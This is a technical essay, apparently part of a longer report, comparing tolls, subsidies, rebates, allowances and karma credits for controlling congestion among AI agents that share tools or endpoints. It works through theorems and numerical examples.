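Ferguson and colleagues first consider the case where the incentive bound β grows without limit. Their Theorem 2 states that tolls can then bring the price of anarchy as low as any incentive could if all agents responded alike. That value is 1 when delay functions are convex, have continuous slopes and never fall with load. The theorem assumes that S_L is above zero.

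By Theorem 3, subsidies can't match this, however large they are. The theorem covers local subsidies and the same kinds of delay function. It assumes that the class of networks contains every multiple of each delay function and at least one network on which agents cause more delay than necessary when there are no tolls or subsidies.

The proof supposes that some local subsidy does bring the price of anarchy down to 1, and derives three properties that it would need.

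1. **Additivity.** A resource with delay ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ affects agents just as two resources in series would, so the rule has to pay the same total for both. Halving a delay function therefore halves its subsidy.
2. **Unboundedness.** If delay still influenced the agents' choices, populations with different sensitivities would divide themselves differently, and at most one of these divisions could be the best. The subsidies therefore have to be so large that delay no longer matters.
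3. **Ordering by marginal cost.** Agents who respond only to subsidies spread out until the subsidies are equal. For this to be the best division, subsidies have to be equal wherever the marginal costs ℓ + fℓ' are equal, and smaller wherever the marginal cost is higher.

When two resources are at their best division, their subsidies are equal. Halving the delay function of the second changes the best division, moving some load from the first to the second. With less load, the first has a lower marginal cost, so its subsidy must rise. The subsidy on the second must fall, because it now carries more load and because additivity halves the payment. The subsidies are no longer equal at the new best division, which contradicts the third property. Tolls avoid the contradiction because halving a toll makes the faster resource more attractive, as the new best division requires.

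The proof depends heavily on the subsidy being local. An operator that knows the pool and its total demand could pay 2 per request at B while B's load is at most 0.49, then reduce the subsidy steadily to zero as the load rises to 0.51. For every sensitivity from 0.5 to 2, B's load would then settle between 0.50 and 0.51, very close to the best split. But this schedule assumes one unit of demand, so the operator would have to recalculate it whenever demand changed. Lump-sum rebates, which agents receive whatever they choose, are another way around the theorem.

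*Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan, 2021) studies agents who each use either a congested public good or an alternative. All agents value money equally, and the planner doesn't know how much each one dislikes the alternative. The paper proves that if a continuous tax is sometimes negative, replacing every negative value with zero gives a tax that does at least as well in the worst case. A negative tax in this model pays agents to use the congested good, like a subsidy at endpoint A, which would only attract more of them. So although the result sounds stronger than Theorem 3, it is no argument against paying agents to use B.

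### Which does better under a limit

Theorems 4 and 5 again limit the size of the incentives. Theorem 4 compares a toll bound and a subsidy bound that give equal guarantees when all agents respond alike. When sensitivities vary, the best subsidy within its bound never has a better guarantee than the best toll within its bound. The subsidy's guarantee is strictly worse in any class of games where a wider spread of sensitivities always worsens the guarantee, even under the best incentive. For example, with linear delays, a toll bound of 1 and a subsidy bound of 0.5 both allow a ratio of 1 when all agents respond alike. In the pool with a spread of 4, the ratio rises to 1.037 with the toll and 1.12 with the subsidy.

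An operator is more likely to have one limit for both instruments. Theorem 5 covers this case for parallel resources with delays of the form af + b, where each agent uses one resource and every resource is in use before the operator introduces any payments. (The two-endpoint pool meets the last condition once demand exceeds one unit.) With S_L·S_U = 1, the best toll and the best subsidy have the same price of anarchy at

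β = 1/S_U.

The subsidy is better below this value and the toll is better above it. Two propositions in the paper give the best payments that are linear in load:

toll: βaf + k·b, where k is the larger of 0 and (β² − 1)/(S_L + S_U + 2β);

subsidy: the smaller of βb and b/(S_L + S_U).

The tolls of 10f and 4.4 come from setting β = 10, since 99/22.5 = 4.4. The subsidy stops growing at b/(S_L + S_U), which is 0.4b for a spread of 4. Beyond that point, a larger budget doesn't improve the guarantee, which stays at the value that limits fixed tolls. The next table shows the results for several spreads.

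| Spread | β at which toll and subsidy tie | Best subsidy, any β | Best toll, β = 1 | Best toll, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.037 | 1.010 | 1.0003 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.120 | 1.037 | 1.0015 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 1.213 | 1.083 | 1.0044 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 1.284 | 1.148 | 1.0121 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.320 | 1.223 | 1.0361 |

With a spread of 100, the best subsidy barely improves on 1.333, the ratio with no payment. A toll with β = 1 removes only about a third of the possible excess delay. An operator with this spread needs either large tolls or better information about its agents.

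Below the tie, the subsidy's advantage is small. For a spread of 4 and β = 0.25, the best subsidy guarantees 1.188 and the best toll 1.202. Above the tie, the toll's advantage grows until it reaches the gap between the subsidy's limit and 1. A toll is therefore the safer choice for an operator that is unsure about the spread and can use a fairly high β. If the operator can only make small payments, the two guarantees are close enough that it can choose on other grounds, such as who should bear the cost.

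The paper's Proposition 4.1 understates the loss from subsidies. It converts the best scaled marginal-cost toll into the subsidy that would have the same effect if all agents had s = 1. In the pool with a spread of 4, this is the subsidy of 0.5 at B, and the proposition's formula gives it a price of anarchy of 1.068. That is below the paper's own limit of 1.12 for the best subsidy. The direct calculation gives 4/3, because all agents with s = 2 go to B. The error arises because the proof rescales the sensitivities so that the highest is 1 but doesn't rescale the toll to match. The corrected figure strengthens the conclusion that subsidies are less robust than tolls.

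These results all assume that each request is too small to matter by itself, which is a poor assumption for 11 coding agents sharing one key. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, by Ferguson, Brown and Marden, extends both main comparisons to finitely many agents. Under the same bound, subsidies still do at least as well as tolls when all agents respond alike, and they still lose more than tolls do when sensitivities vary.

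With finitely many agents, the worst equilibria can also be easy to disturb. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) studies local tolls when all agents respond alike. It proves that in any game that reaches the highest possible ratio, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in the best division. Likewise, in the pool without payments, A and B both cost 1 when every request is at A. If agents strongly prefer their equilibrium choices, the equilibrium must be relatively efficient. The worst-case ratios are therefore better read as guarantees than as predictions of everyday performance. But the proof doesn't cover agents with different sensitivities.

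### What tolls need in order to work

Theorem 2 fails if some agents never receive the price and so have a sensitivity of zero, because a toll multiplied by zero can't outweigh a delay. In the pool, such agents use A whenever it is faster than B. If they account for 40% of requests, large tolls can still bring A's share close to one half by moving other agents to B. If they account for 70%, A's share can't fall below 0.7 and the ratio can't fall below 1.053. Raising the toll would charge their vendors more without changing which option these agents use.

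The tolls may also have to be large. Those of 10f and 4.4 collect between 4.5 and 4.9 per unit of demand, about six times the total delay in the pool. Agents that can go elsewhere might do so, and the theory doesn't count them because it holds demand fixed. Brown and Marden give a general bound for the universal toll when all agents share one unknown sensitivity of at least S_L:

price of anarchy ≤ (1 + κS_L)/(κS_L).

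When S_L = 0.5, this formula requires κ = 40 to guarantee a ratio of 1.05, so the toll on each request is 40 times the total delay that the request adds.

Less extreme tolls may be enough on ordinary networks. In one of Brown and Marden's examples, three groups of traffic share a network of 13 links whose delays rise with the fourth power of load. One group has a sensitivity of 100 and the other two have 0.1, a thousandfold difference. The ratio is 1.31 without tolls, 1.19 when κ is 0.1, and below 1.05 when κ is 5 or more.

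The simulations also covered 2,314 variations with different links, delays, traffic and sensitivities. At κ = 0.5, three quarters had a ratio below 1.01. These were random variations of one network, so some omitted case could be much worse. Still, the simulations suggest that an operator should start with a modest toll and measure the result before charging several times the delay.

Good information about sensitivities can replace large tolls. In *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026) credit earlier papers, including one by Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden and one by Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian, with working out exactly which traffic patterns tolls can produce when users value time and money differently. Every user of a link faces the same toll, so the operator doesn't have to identify which users are sensitive. Graf and colleagues extend the theory to traffic that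 changes over time. They show that tolls can produce any flow in which traffic stays at the destination once it arrives, provided that all traffic shares one destination, every link takes some time to cross, and some technical conditions hold.

Computing such tolls requires knowing how sensitivities are distributed in the population. If the operator of the pool knows that half the requests have s = 0.5 and half have s = 2, any fixed toll at A between 0.25 and 1 produces the best split. If every request has s = 1, only a toll of exactly 0.5 does. Known differences in sensitivity can therefore make the operator's task easier. The 1.12 limit on fixed tolls applies when the operator knows the network but not the sensitivities.

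### When a payment makes delay worse

An operator may care more about whether a new scheme increases total delay than about how close it brings that delay to the minimum. Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, measure this risk with a "perversity index", the worst-case ratio of total delay under the scheme to total delay without it. A value above 1 means the scheme increases total delay in at least one case.

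Tolls and subsidies can easily increase total delay in the pool when traffic is light. Suppose demand is only half a unit. Without payments, every request goes to A, and total delay is 0.25, the minimum possible. If all agents have s = 2, the marginal-cost toll moves a third of them to B and raises total delay to 0.278. The subsidy of 0.4 at B moves 60% of them there and raises total delay to 0.34, which is 36% more than without payments.

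For parallel resources, Brown and Marden identify all the local schemes that never do this. The payment has to have the form

κ₁ℓ + κ₂fℓ', with κ₁ above −1/S_U and κ₂ between 0 and κ₁ + 1/S_U.

If κ₁ is zero, the operator may charge at most 1/S_U times the marginal-cost toll, which would be the right toll if every agent had the highest sensitivity. In the pool, this limits the toll at A to 0.5f, and the same condition limits a subsidy at B to 0.25. The table compares these safe payments with the earlier ones.

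| Payment | Total delay at half a unit of demand, all s = 2 | Worst ratio at one unit of demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 1.333 |
| Subsidy of 0.4 at B | 0.340 | 1.120 |
| Subsidy of 0.25 at B | 0.250 | 1.188 |
| Toll of f at A | 0.278 | 1.037 |
| Toll of 0.5f at A | 0.250 | 1.120 |
| Tolls of 19.5f at A and 9.5 at B | 0.250 | 1.002 |

Avoiding harm in quiet periods makes small tolls and subsidies less effective. Only tolls can make up for this by growing, as the last row shows. That row uses κ₂ = 10 and κ₁ = 9.5, the largest difference the condition allows.

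No such guarantee exists once agents combine several resources and some of them hardly respond to prices. In Brown and Marden's main example, there are two units of traffic and four routes. In terms of agents, suppose that tools X and Y each have a delay equal to their load, and that a job can use

- X, followed by a step that always takes 1;
- a step that always takes 1, followed by Y;
- X followed by Y;
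- a separate service that always takes 3.

Without tolls, half the jobs use X with a fixed step and half use Y with a fixed step. Each job takes 2, so total delay is 4, the minimum. Suppose the operator charges the marginal-cost toll at X and Y, and half the agents have s = 1 and half have s = 0. In one equilibrium, all the agents with s = 0, who ignore the toll, use both X and Y, which puts a full unit of load on each tool. Every route through X or Y then costs the sensitive agents at least 3, including the toll, so they use the separate service. Total delay rises to 5. The toll does harm because half the agents can now fill both tools, whereas before each tool served a different half.

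The sensitive agents in this example are indifferent between the separate service and a single tolled tool, so the harm depends on how they break the tie. Brown and Marden's general proof changes the delays slightly so that these agents strictly prefer the separate service, and it replaces the sensitivity of exactly zero with a small positive one. The proof shows that if sensitivities can be arbitrarily close to zero, any local scheme that improves the price of anarchy over all networks must increase total delay on at least one of them. This result covers negative tolls, so it also applies to subsidies.

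The theorem doesn't show how large or how common the harm is, and it doesn't apply to an operator that can guarantee a minimum sensitivity. The perversity index cannot exceed the price of anarchy, because total delay without payments is never below the minimum. When S_L is above zero, tolls large enough to bring the price of anarchy close to 1 can therefore do little harm. Before raising the tolls, an operator whose agents chain several tools should check that every vendor passes the price on to its agent.

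## Choosing the zero point: rebates, allowances and who joins

The tolls of 10f at A and 4.4 at B nearly remove the loss from unknown sensitivity, but they collect about six times the total delay in the pool. The operator can return this money without changing what the agents do. Suppose it pays agents 10 for every request at either endpoint. After the tolls, an agent receives 10 − 10f for a request at A and 5.6 for a request at B. With one unit of demand, f is at most 1, so neither amount is ever negative and the scheme consists entirely of rewards.

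The extra 10 lowers an agent's cost by 10s at both endpoints, so the difference in cost between them stays the same. The worst ratio is still 1.0015, compared with 1.12 for the subsidy of 0.4 at B.

These tolls are therefore robust because of how steeply they change with load, not because agents pay them. A lump-sum rebate like this one moves the zero point without changing that slope.

### Why a constant is not a local subsidy

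Theorem 3 rules out subsidies this robust only if they are local. A local rule would have to attach the 10 to each resource instead of each request. Suppose a job can use either one tool with a delay of 2 or two tools in a row with a delay of 1 each. The total delay is the same, but the second route earns 10 more. An agent with s = 0.5 would accept 5 extra units of delay to collect the extra 10, and an agent with s = 2 would accept 20. Agents would therefore look for the longest chain of tools.

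The additivity condition in the proof by Ferguson and colleagues excludes such payments. The constant also violates every incentive bound. As A's load approaches zero, its delay also approaches zero but the payment approaches 10, so at a low enough load the payment exceeds any fixed multiple of the delay.

To use the constant safely, the operator has to pay it once per job, so it must know where each job begins and ends. This is easy in the two-endpoint pool, where each job is one request. For agents that chain tools, a gateway could pay the rebate when it admits a job and then charge a toll at each tool.

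### The same freedom when agents report their values

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to get useful information out of self-interested agents, has a close counterpart to the lump-sum rebate. In a Groves scheme, agents report how much each possible allocation is worth to them, and the operator picks the allocation x with the highest total reported value. It then pays each agent the sum of what the others reported for x, minus a free term h. Agent i ends up with

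(i's own value for x) + (the others' reported values for x) − h.

If agent i reports truthfully, the first two terms add up to the total that the operator maximises. A false report can only move the operator to an allocation where this sum is lower or the same. The free term may depend on the others' reports but not on i's, so it affects only whether money flows in or out, not what i should report.

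With h = 0, the operator pays each agent the value of everyone else's allocation, which adds up to n − 1 times the total value for n agents. Edward Clarke's version sets h to the total value that the others could have had if agent i were absent. Agent i then pays the difference between that total and what the others have when it is present, which is the harm it causes them. The marginal-cost toll charges for the same harm, but the operator computes it from load and delay instead of from the agents' reports.

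Suppose three agents want one fast slot, which is worth 5, 3 and 2 to them. The agent that values it at 5 gets it under every version. Positive amounts in the table are amounts an agent receives.

| Free term | Agent with value 5 | Agent with value 3 | Agent with value 2 | Operator's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +5 | +5 | −10 |
| Clarke | −3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Clarke, with part of the money returned | −2.33 | +0.67 | +1 | +0.67 |

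Without a free term, the operator spends 10 to hand out a slot worth 5. With a hundred agents and the same highest value, it would spend 495. *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) notes that Clarke's version avoids a deficit under fairly weak conditions, but it generally leaves a surplus, which an operator that runs the pool as a business can keep. If the agents own the pool together, nobody is left to receive the money, and *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) calls it "burned".

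The last row uses Ruggiero Cavallo's idea, summarised in *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022), of running Clarke's version first and then returning as much money as possible without changing anyone's incentives. Here each agent gets a third of what the operator would have collected from the other two alone. This share cannot depend on the agent's own report, or the agent would adjust its report to get more. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no Groves scheme can return all the money for every possible set of values. However, *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) reports that Groves schemes can return a large fraction of auction revenue when there are many agents. It also gives a scheme outside the Groves family that balances the budget exactly and still achieves 99% of the possible value with at least 14 agents.

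Groves schemes don't solve the problem of unknown sensitivity, however. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* that these schemes assume money means the same to every agent. An agent with sensitivity s that would save d units of delay is willing to pay d/s. An agent that would save 3 units and has s = 2 therefore reports 1.5, while one that would save only 1 unit but has s = 0.5 reports 2 and gets the slot. Both reports are truthful in money, but the pool saves two fewer units of delay than it could have.

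### When agents can stay away

A lump sum does not change an agent's choice as long as it applies equally to every option the agent has. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) gives an example in which nine units of agents must each choose one of two destinations. The delay is 6x + 33 at the first and 4x at the second, where x is the load at that destination. Without tolls, 0.5 units choose the first. The best division sends 2 units there, and the marginal-cost tolls at that division are 12 and 28. Since every agent must choose one of the two, only the difference of 16 affects their choices. The operator could just as well charge 0 and 16, or pay agents 16 at the first destination and nothing at the second.

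If agents can also stay away, they have a third option, which normally involves no payment. Adding the same constant to the payments for the other two options then changes how those options compare with staying away, so the zero point affects how many agents join.

The simplest case has a single resource whose delay equals its load, x. One unit of agents might use it, and its value to them is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Let s = 1 for all of them. An agent joins if its value exceeds the delay, so without payments the agents with values above 1/2 join and the load is 1/2. (With a single resource, as Su and colleagues note, a cutoff like this often describes who joins.)

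Total delay no longer works as the measure of success, because it would be lowest if everyone stayed away. The operator should instead maximise the users' total value minus their total delay:

(x − x²/2) − x² = x − (3/2)x².

This is highest at x = 1/3, where it equals 1/6. At the unpriced load of 1/2 it is only 1/8.

A toll of 1/3 produces the best load. The agent at the cutoff has a value of 2/3, which just covers the delay of 1/3 and the toll of 1/3. The toll raises 1/9. Paying 1/3 to every agent that stays away gives the same cutoff, since an agent that joins gives up 1/3. But two thirds of the agents stay away, so this costs 2/9. If another unit of idle agents registers only to collect the payment, the cost rises to 5/9.

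| Scheme | Load | Value minus delay | Agents' gain after payments | Operator's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Toll of 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/18 | +1/9 |
| Toll of 1/3, revenue shared equally | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1/3 to each agent that stays away | 1/3 | 1/6 | 7/18 | −2/9 |
| The same, with a unit of idle agents | 1/3 | 1/6 | 13/18 | −5/9 |

The better load is worth 1/24 more than the unpriced one. The operator spends more than five times that amount if it gets the better load by paying agents to stay away, or more than thirteen times if the idle agents register. Sharing out the toll revenue is much safer, since the operator can never pay out more than it has collected. Idle agents can still claim a share, but this reduces what the other agents receive. Compared with having no scheme, each agent that still uses the resource loses 1/18, while each agent that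 never used it gains 1/9.

The two-endpoint pool also changes when agents can choose whether to send a request. The next table adds three lump-sum rebates to the tolls of 10f and 4.4. In cells with two figures, the first is for a population with s = 0.5 and the second for one with s = 2. Charges are shown as positive numbers.

| Rebate per request | Net payment at A | Net payment at B | Operator's balance | Cost to an agent of sending a request |
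|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.33 / +4.67 | +4.4 | +4.90 / +4.52 | 3.2 / 9.8 |
| 4.4 | +0.93 / +0.27 | 0 | +0.50 / +0.12 | 1 / 1 |
| 10 | −4.67 / −5.33 | −5.6 | −5.10 / −5.48 | −1.8 / −10.2 |

The split between A and B is the same in every row. With no rebate, an agent with s = 2 stays away unless its request is worth at least 9.8, although one more request at B costs the pool only 1. With a rebate of 10, the cost of a request is negative, so agents gain by sending requests they don't need. The all-reward scheme from the start of this section works only if the number of requests is fixed.

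A rebate of 4.4 avoids both problems. It cancels the toll at B, where one more request delays nobody else, and leaves a net charge of 10f − 4.4 at A. Sending a request then costs an agent exactly 1 whatever its sensitivity, so agents send the requests that are worth more than they cost the pool. The operator also collects at most 0.50 instead of 4.90, which mostly answers the objection that robust tolls must be very large. To set this rebate, the operator must know that B is uncrowded and that each request uses only one endpoint.

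### Entrants and duplicates

The question of entry arose in environmental economics when governments considered paying firms to pollute less. In *Taxes versus subsidies*, Baumol and Oates (1988) ask whether subsidies can allocate resources as efficiently as fees. For a fixed set of firms, a tax on each unit of pollution and an equal payment for each unit avoided give the same incentive to cut pollution. But the payment also makes the industry more profitable. The classic finding is that subsidies draw in new firms, and that total pollution can end up higher than if the government had done nothing.

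The same can happen in a pool. Suppose ten vendors each run an agent that sends two requests a minute. The operator pays for each request that an agent gives up, and all ten agents drop to one request, which cuts the load from 20 to 10. The payment may also make it worthwhile to run agents that were previously not worth their fixed costs. If more than ten of these join, each sending one request and collecting one payment, the load exceeds the original 20. A toll can't have this effect, because it makes joining less attractive. (Vendors may also send more requests beforehand so that they have more to give up, which is a separate problem of baselines.)

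Copying an AI agent costs much less than building a factory. When one participant poses as many, it is called a Sybil attack, a term from John Douceur's 2002 work. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) relates this to false-name manipulation in mechanism design, where one economic actor takes part under several names. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) explains that the classical theory offers little protection because it defines its guarantees for each reported identity and treats every identity as a separate agent.

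In the fast-slot example, the agent with a value of 2 receives 1 under the version that returns part of the money. If it registers a duplicate that reports a value of zero, there are four identities, and each receives a quarter of what the operator would have collected from the other three. The agent and its duplicate get 0.75 each, or 1.50 together. Truthful reporting is still the best policy for each identity, but the agent receives more with two identities than with one.

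A toll on use gives no such advantage, because a vendor pays the same total whether it sends 100 requests from 50 agents or from one. The risk comes from anything the operator gives out per identity, such as rebates, starting credits, free tiers and payments for staying away. *Sybil-Proof Mechanism for Information Propagation with Budgets* (2024) finds the same weakness in schemes that reward people for passing on information, where participants can invent networks of contacts to collect more.

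Some evidence suggests that agents already far outnumber the people behind them. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an average of almost 90 agents per person. Running many agents is not in itself an attack, but a rebate per agent would pay an owner of 90 agents 90 times as much as an owner of one.

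The remedies all make identities costly or tie them to something scarce. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) says that creating another agent identity costs almost nothing. It recommends limits on how fast participants can create identities, registration costs for operators, and monitoring for suspicious patterns. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that the proofs of personhood that humans use don't transfer to AI agents because they rely on biometrics or social ties. It suggests that an operator's attestation or a deposit might serve instead, but says no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct.

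When rebates recur, it matters whether the registration fee is charged once or every round. In the single-resource example, an idle agent collects 1/3 every round, so it recovers a one-off fee of 3 after nine rounds. A fee of at least 1/3 per round would deter idle agents, but it would also cancel the payment for staying away. A provider that already bills companies can more simply pay rebates to each billing account, regardless of how many agents the account covers.

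### Agents with no money of their own

A toll also works only if the agent can pay it. Economists say an agent has limited liability when it cannot lose more than it has, which caps penalties but not rewards. Most AI agents have no assets. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) quotes a source that calls this a "huge limiting factor" and lists efforts to change it, from cryptocurrency wallets to products that let agents make purchases through existing payment networks.

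Until then the vendor has to pass the toll on, usually through an allowance from which the operator deducts each toll. If an agent has 20 credits and each request at the tolled endpoint costs about 5, the agent runs out after about four requests. The operator can then let further requests through for free or refuse them, which turns the toll into a quota. Penalties on an agent with limited funds always end in one of these two ways, so an operator that wants large tolls has to hand out large allowances first.

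An allowance of credits given in advance is a lump-sum rebate, and spending it down is a toll. Whether the combination works depends on what happens to unspent credits. If the agent or its vendor can keep them or exchange them for money, every credit spent is a loss, and the agent still weighs the toll. If they expire at midnight, the toll has no effect on an agent that doesn't expect to run out. An agent with credits for 20 fast requests and only 15 requests to send before then will use the fast endpoint for all of them. With 40 requests, it has to ration its credits, and if it plans well it saves them for the 20 most urgent.

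In this last case the agent compares a delay now with a delay later, so its sensitivity to money doesn't affect its choice. The operator no longer needs to guess that sensitivity, but it does need to know how many requests the agent will have.

Credits of this kind usually stay inside one provider. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a cryptocurrency whose value tracks the cost of running AI models, describes it as a problem that agents cannot hand quotas to each other or move prepaid balances between vendors. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests tying community currencies for agents to shared compute. However, restricting transfers is useful for controlling congestion, because once agents can sell credits for money, their sensitivity to money affects their choices again, and well-funded vendors can buy priority.

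### Credits that agents earn by waiting

An operator can also let agents earn credits by giving way and spend them to go first. These non-tradable credits are often called karma. The scheme acts as a toll and a subsidy at the same time, without using money.

In the two-endpoint pool, suppose each request at A costs one credit, each request at B earns one, and nobody can go into debt. Apart from the starting balance, each agent can send at most half its requests to A. Since A is faster at that load, agents want to spend what they earn, so over time half the requests go to each endpoint. This is the best split, and it is the same for s = 0.5 and s = 2. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) mentions earlier work that used an artificial currency instead of tolls in the same way, on a network of two roads.

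A fixed exchange rate can become wrong when demand changes. With ten units of demand, only 5% of requests should go to A, so a request there should use 19 times as many credits as a request at B earns. At the old rate of one for one, agents would earn far more credits than they could use. A would fill until its delay reached 1, and total delay would be 10, the same as with no scheme. A fixed rate also doesn't control when agents use their credits. Identical agents that start with the same balance could all use A in one round and B in the next, which gives the right average split but the worst possible delay in every round.

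Bidding fixes both problems. In the highway scheme in Elokda and colleagues' 2025 paper, drivers bid karma each day to use priority lanes. The highest bidders enter, up to the number that can drive without congestion, and pay either their own bid or the lowest winning bid, so the price adjusts to demand. At the end of the day, the system redistributes all the payments among the users. This leaves the winners with less karma for the next day and those who gave way with more, so users are "playing against their future selves".

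In such a scheme, the limit on entry prevents congestion, as any cap would, and karma decides which agents get the places. Karma is useful because, without money or repetition, an operator can hardly learn who is in a hurry. Elokda and colleagues cite a theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 for one-off decisions with at least three possible outcomes. Any rule that always rewards truthful reports, and never misses a chance to make someone better off without making others worse off, must amount to picking a user at random and granting that user's wish. If a rule favoured urgent requests, everyone would report the highest urgency. Karma discourages this because users have to give up karma to make such a report.

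The 2022 paper models a large population in which two randomly chosen agents repeatedly compete for one place. It proves that a stationary equilibrium exists, meaning a stable pattern of bids and balances from which no agent gains by deviating. In its numerical results for identical agents, the allocation is efficient and fair as long as the agents care enough about the future. The 2025 paper shows that under natural conditions the equilibrium maximises long-run Nash welfare, the product of the agents' long-run benefits. Doubling one agent's scale of benefits doesn't change which allocation maximises this product, so the operator doesn't have to compare one agent's urgency with another's.

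The main obstacle for AI agents is that karma depends on the future. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), an experimental study with human subjects, describes karma as suited to allocations that recur often and have no end in sight. An agent that exists for one task can't use its credits later, so it would bid them all at once. The balance should therefore belong to the vendor's account, and the agent needs an instruction or a budget that reflects what credits will be worth to later agents. A ban on trading also doesn't stop vendors from using duplicate identities, since a vendor can route an urgent request through whichever of its identities has the most karma.

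*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) is a credit scheme for shared computing. Each user has a fair share of the pool, part of which is guaranteed. Users earn a credit when someone borrows a unit they donated, and spend one for every unit they borrow. Each period they also receive free credits for the part of their share that isn't guaranteed. When demand exceeds supply, the users with the most credits borrow first. In an example with three users who have the same average demand, the standard method of dividing capacity afresh each period gives one user 10 units in total and another only 5, while *Karma* gives each of them 8. On production workloads, *Karma* kept average performance the same and reduced the disparity between users by a factor of up to about 2.4.

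Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that when the scheme guarantees none of the share, a user never gains by overstating its demand. Understating it can raise a user's total by at most half, and only if the user knows everyone's future demands. The scheme is weaker against users who change or duplicate their identities. A newcomer starts with the average balance, so a vendor that has spent most of its credits would do better to leave and return under a new name. A duplicate identity also gets its own fair share unless the operator assigns shares by account.

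Agents that contribute their own capacity can also leave, so a credit scheme has to be better for them than keeping that capacity to themselves. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) shows that *Karma* doesn't always do this when the operator guarantees agents less than their full share. The paper proposes giving lenders priority in recovering what they lent. In its example, three agents each contribute one unit per round for three rounds. Two of them want two units in every round, while the third wants nothing in the first two rounds and six units in the last. Dividing capacity afresh each round gives them 4, 4 and 1 useful units. With lender priority, the third agent has two credits by the last round and the others each owe one, so it receives all three units and everyone ends with 3.

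Zahedi and Freeman prove that no scheme that applies the same rules to all agents can at once give lenders this priority, leave no useful capacity idle and make truthful reporting always the best policy. Their mechanism, LendRecoup, has the first two properties. Under it, an agent cannot gain in the current round by misreporting its demand, but may gain over several rounds.

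## When the agent's need or usual demand is unknown

Besides an agent's sensitivity, an operator may not know how much of the resource the agent's task requires, so it can't tell a wasteful agent from one with a hard job. It may also not know how much the agent would have used without any scheme, which it needs to calculate a reward for using less. Legal scholars have argued for rewards over penalties when need is unknown, but electricity trials suggest that rewards are expensive and weak when usual demand is unknown.

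### Punishing agents that cannot comply

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, ask when a lawmaker should reward people for following a rule and when it should punish them for breaking it. A carrot is a payment to someone the lawmaker has checked and found complying, and a stick is a payment by someone it has checked and found violating. Each person either complies fully or not at all, and complying takes some effort.

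If everyone can comply at about the same cost and the lawmaker knows that cost, penalties are better than rewards. With a fine set above that cost, everyone complies and nobody pays, whereas a reward would have to go to everyone. *Carrots, Sticks, and the Multiplication Effect* (2010), an earlier paper by the same two scholars, adds that a lawmaker can reuse a threat after people obey it, while a reward is used up each time someone complies.

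The argument reverses when the lawmaker doesn't know who can comply. A fine for failing to compose songs would mostly hit people without musical talent. In another example, 100 of a province's one million residents know something about a criminal organisation, and coming forward would cost each of them $1 million. The government can offer a $1 million reward and pay it 100 times. To get the same result with fines, it would have to threaten every resident with a $1 million fine and then collect it from the 999,900 who know nothing.

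An operator faces the same problem if it tells agents to finish each task within 20 calls to a crowded tool. Suppose ten agents out of 100 have tasks that take 40 calls however well they plan. A fine for exceeding the limit would fall on these ten, while a reward for meeting it would go to the other 90. If 90 agents have such tasks, the fine would fall on 90 agents that wasted no calls, while the reward would require only ten payments. The operator can't tell from the request log which tasks needed the extra calls.

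De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci also favour rewards when a rule requires far more of a few people than of everyone else. If the cheapest way to keep a beach clean is for one visitor to clean it full-time, at a cost of $1,000, a threatened fine would get the work done but leave that visitor $1,000 poorer. An operator does something similar when it makes one vendor move a huge indexing job to the night so that everyone else's requests run faster. The vendor can refuse a reward that doesn't cover its costs, but an operator could use penalties to impose those costs without compensation, so vendors that distrust the operator have good reason to prefer rewards.

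### Why a toll is not a fine

This is consistent with the finding that tolls are more robust when the operator can't see the agents' types, because fines and tolls have different purposes. A fine is for conduct that the lawmaker wants to stop, and it works best when nobody pays it, whereas a toll is a price that the operator expects some agents to pay. In the two-endpoint pool, half the requests still go to A under the best toll, and the agents that send them have broken no rule.

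Suppose ten agents each have one job to run in the busy hour. Moving the job to a quiet hour would cause 1 unit of delay for six of them and 10 units for the other four, and the operator doesn't know which are which. Each job that moves saves the other agents 4 units, so the operator wants only those six to move. A toll of 4 on the busy hour achieves this, since six agents move and four pay. A reward of 4 for moving works too. Neither requires the operator to know any agent's need. The operator would cause waste only if it insisted on every agent moving, with a fine above 10, because four agents would then each lose 10 units to save the others 4.

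Sensitivity hardly matters here either, because each agent faces a yes-or-no choice and the relevant values, 1 and 10 units of delay, are far apart. For s from 0.5 to 2, a payment of 4 counts as 2 to 8 units, which is always between them. But in the two-endpoint pool, even a small difference in sensitivity changes how many agents end up at each endpoint.

The toll and the reward still distribute the money differently. The table leaves out the delay that agents save when others move.

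| Scheme | Each of the six that move | Each of the four that stay | Operator's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll of 4 | −1 | −4 | +16 |
| Toll of 4, revenue shared equally | +0.6 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Reward of 4 | +3 | 0 | −24 |
| Reward of 4, funded by an equal charge on all ten | +0.6 | −2.4 | 0 |

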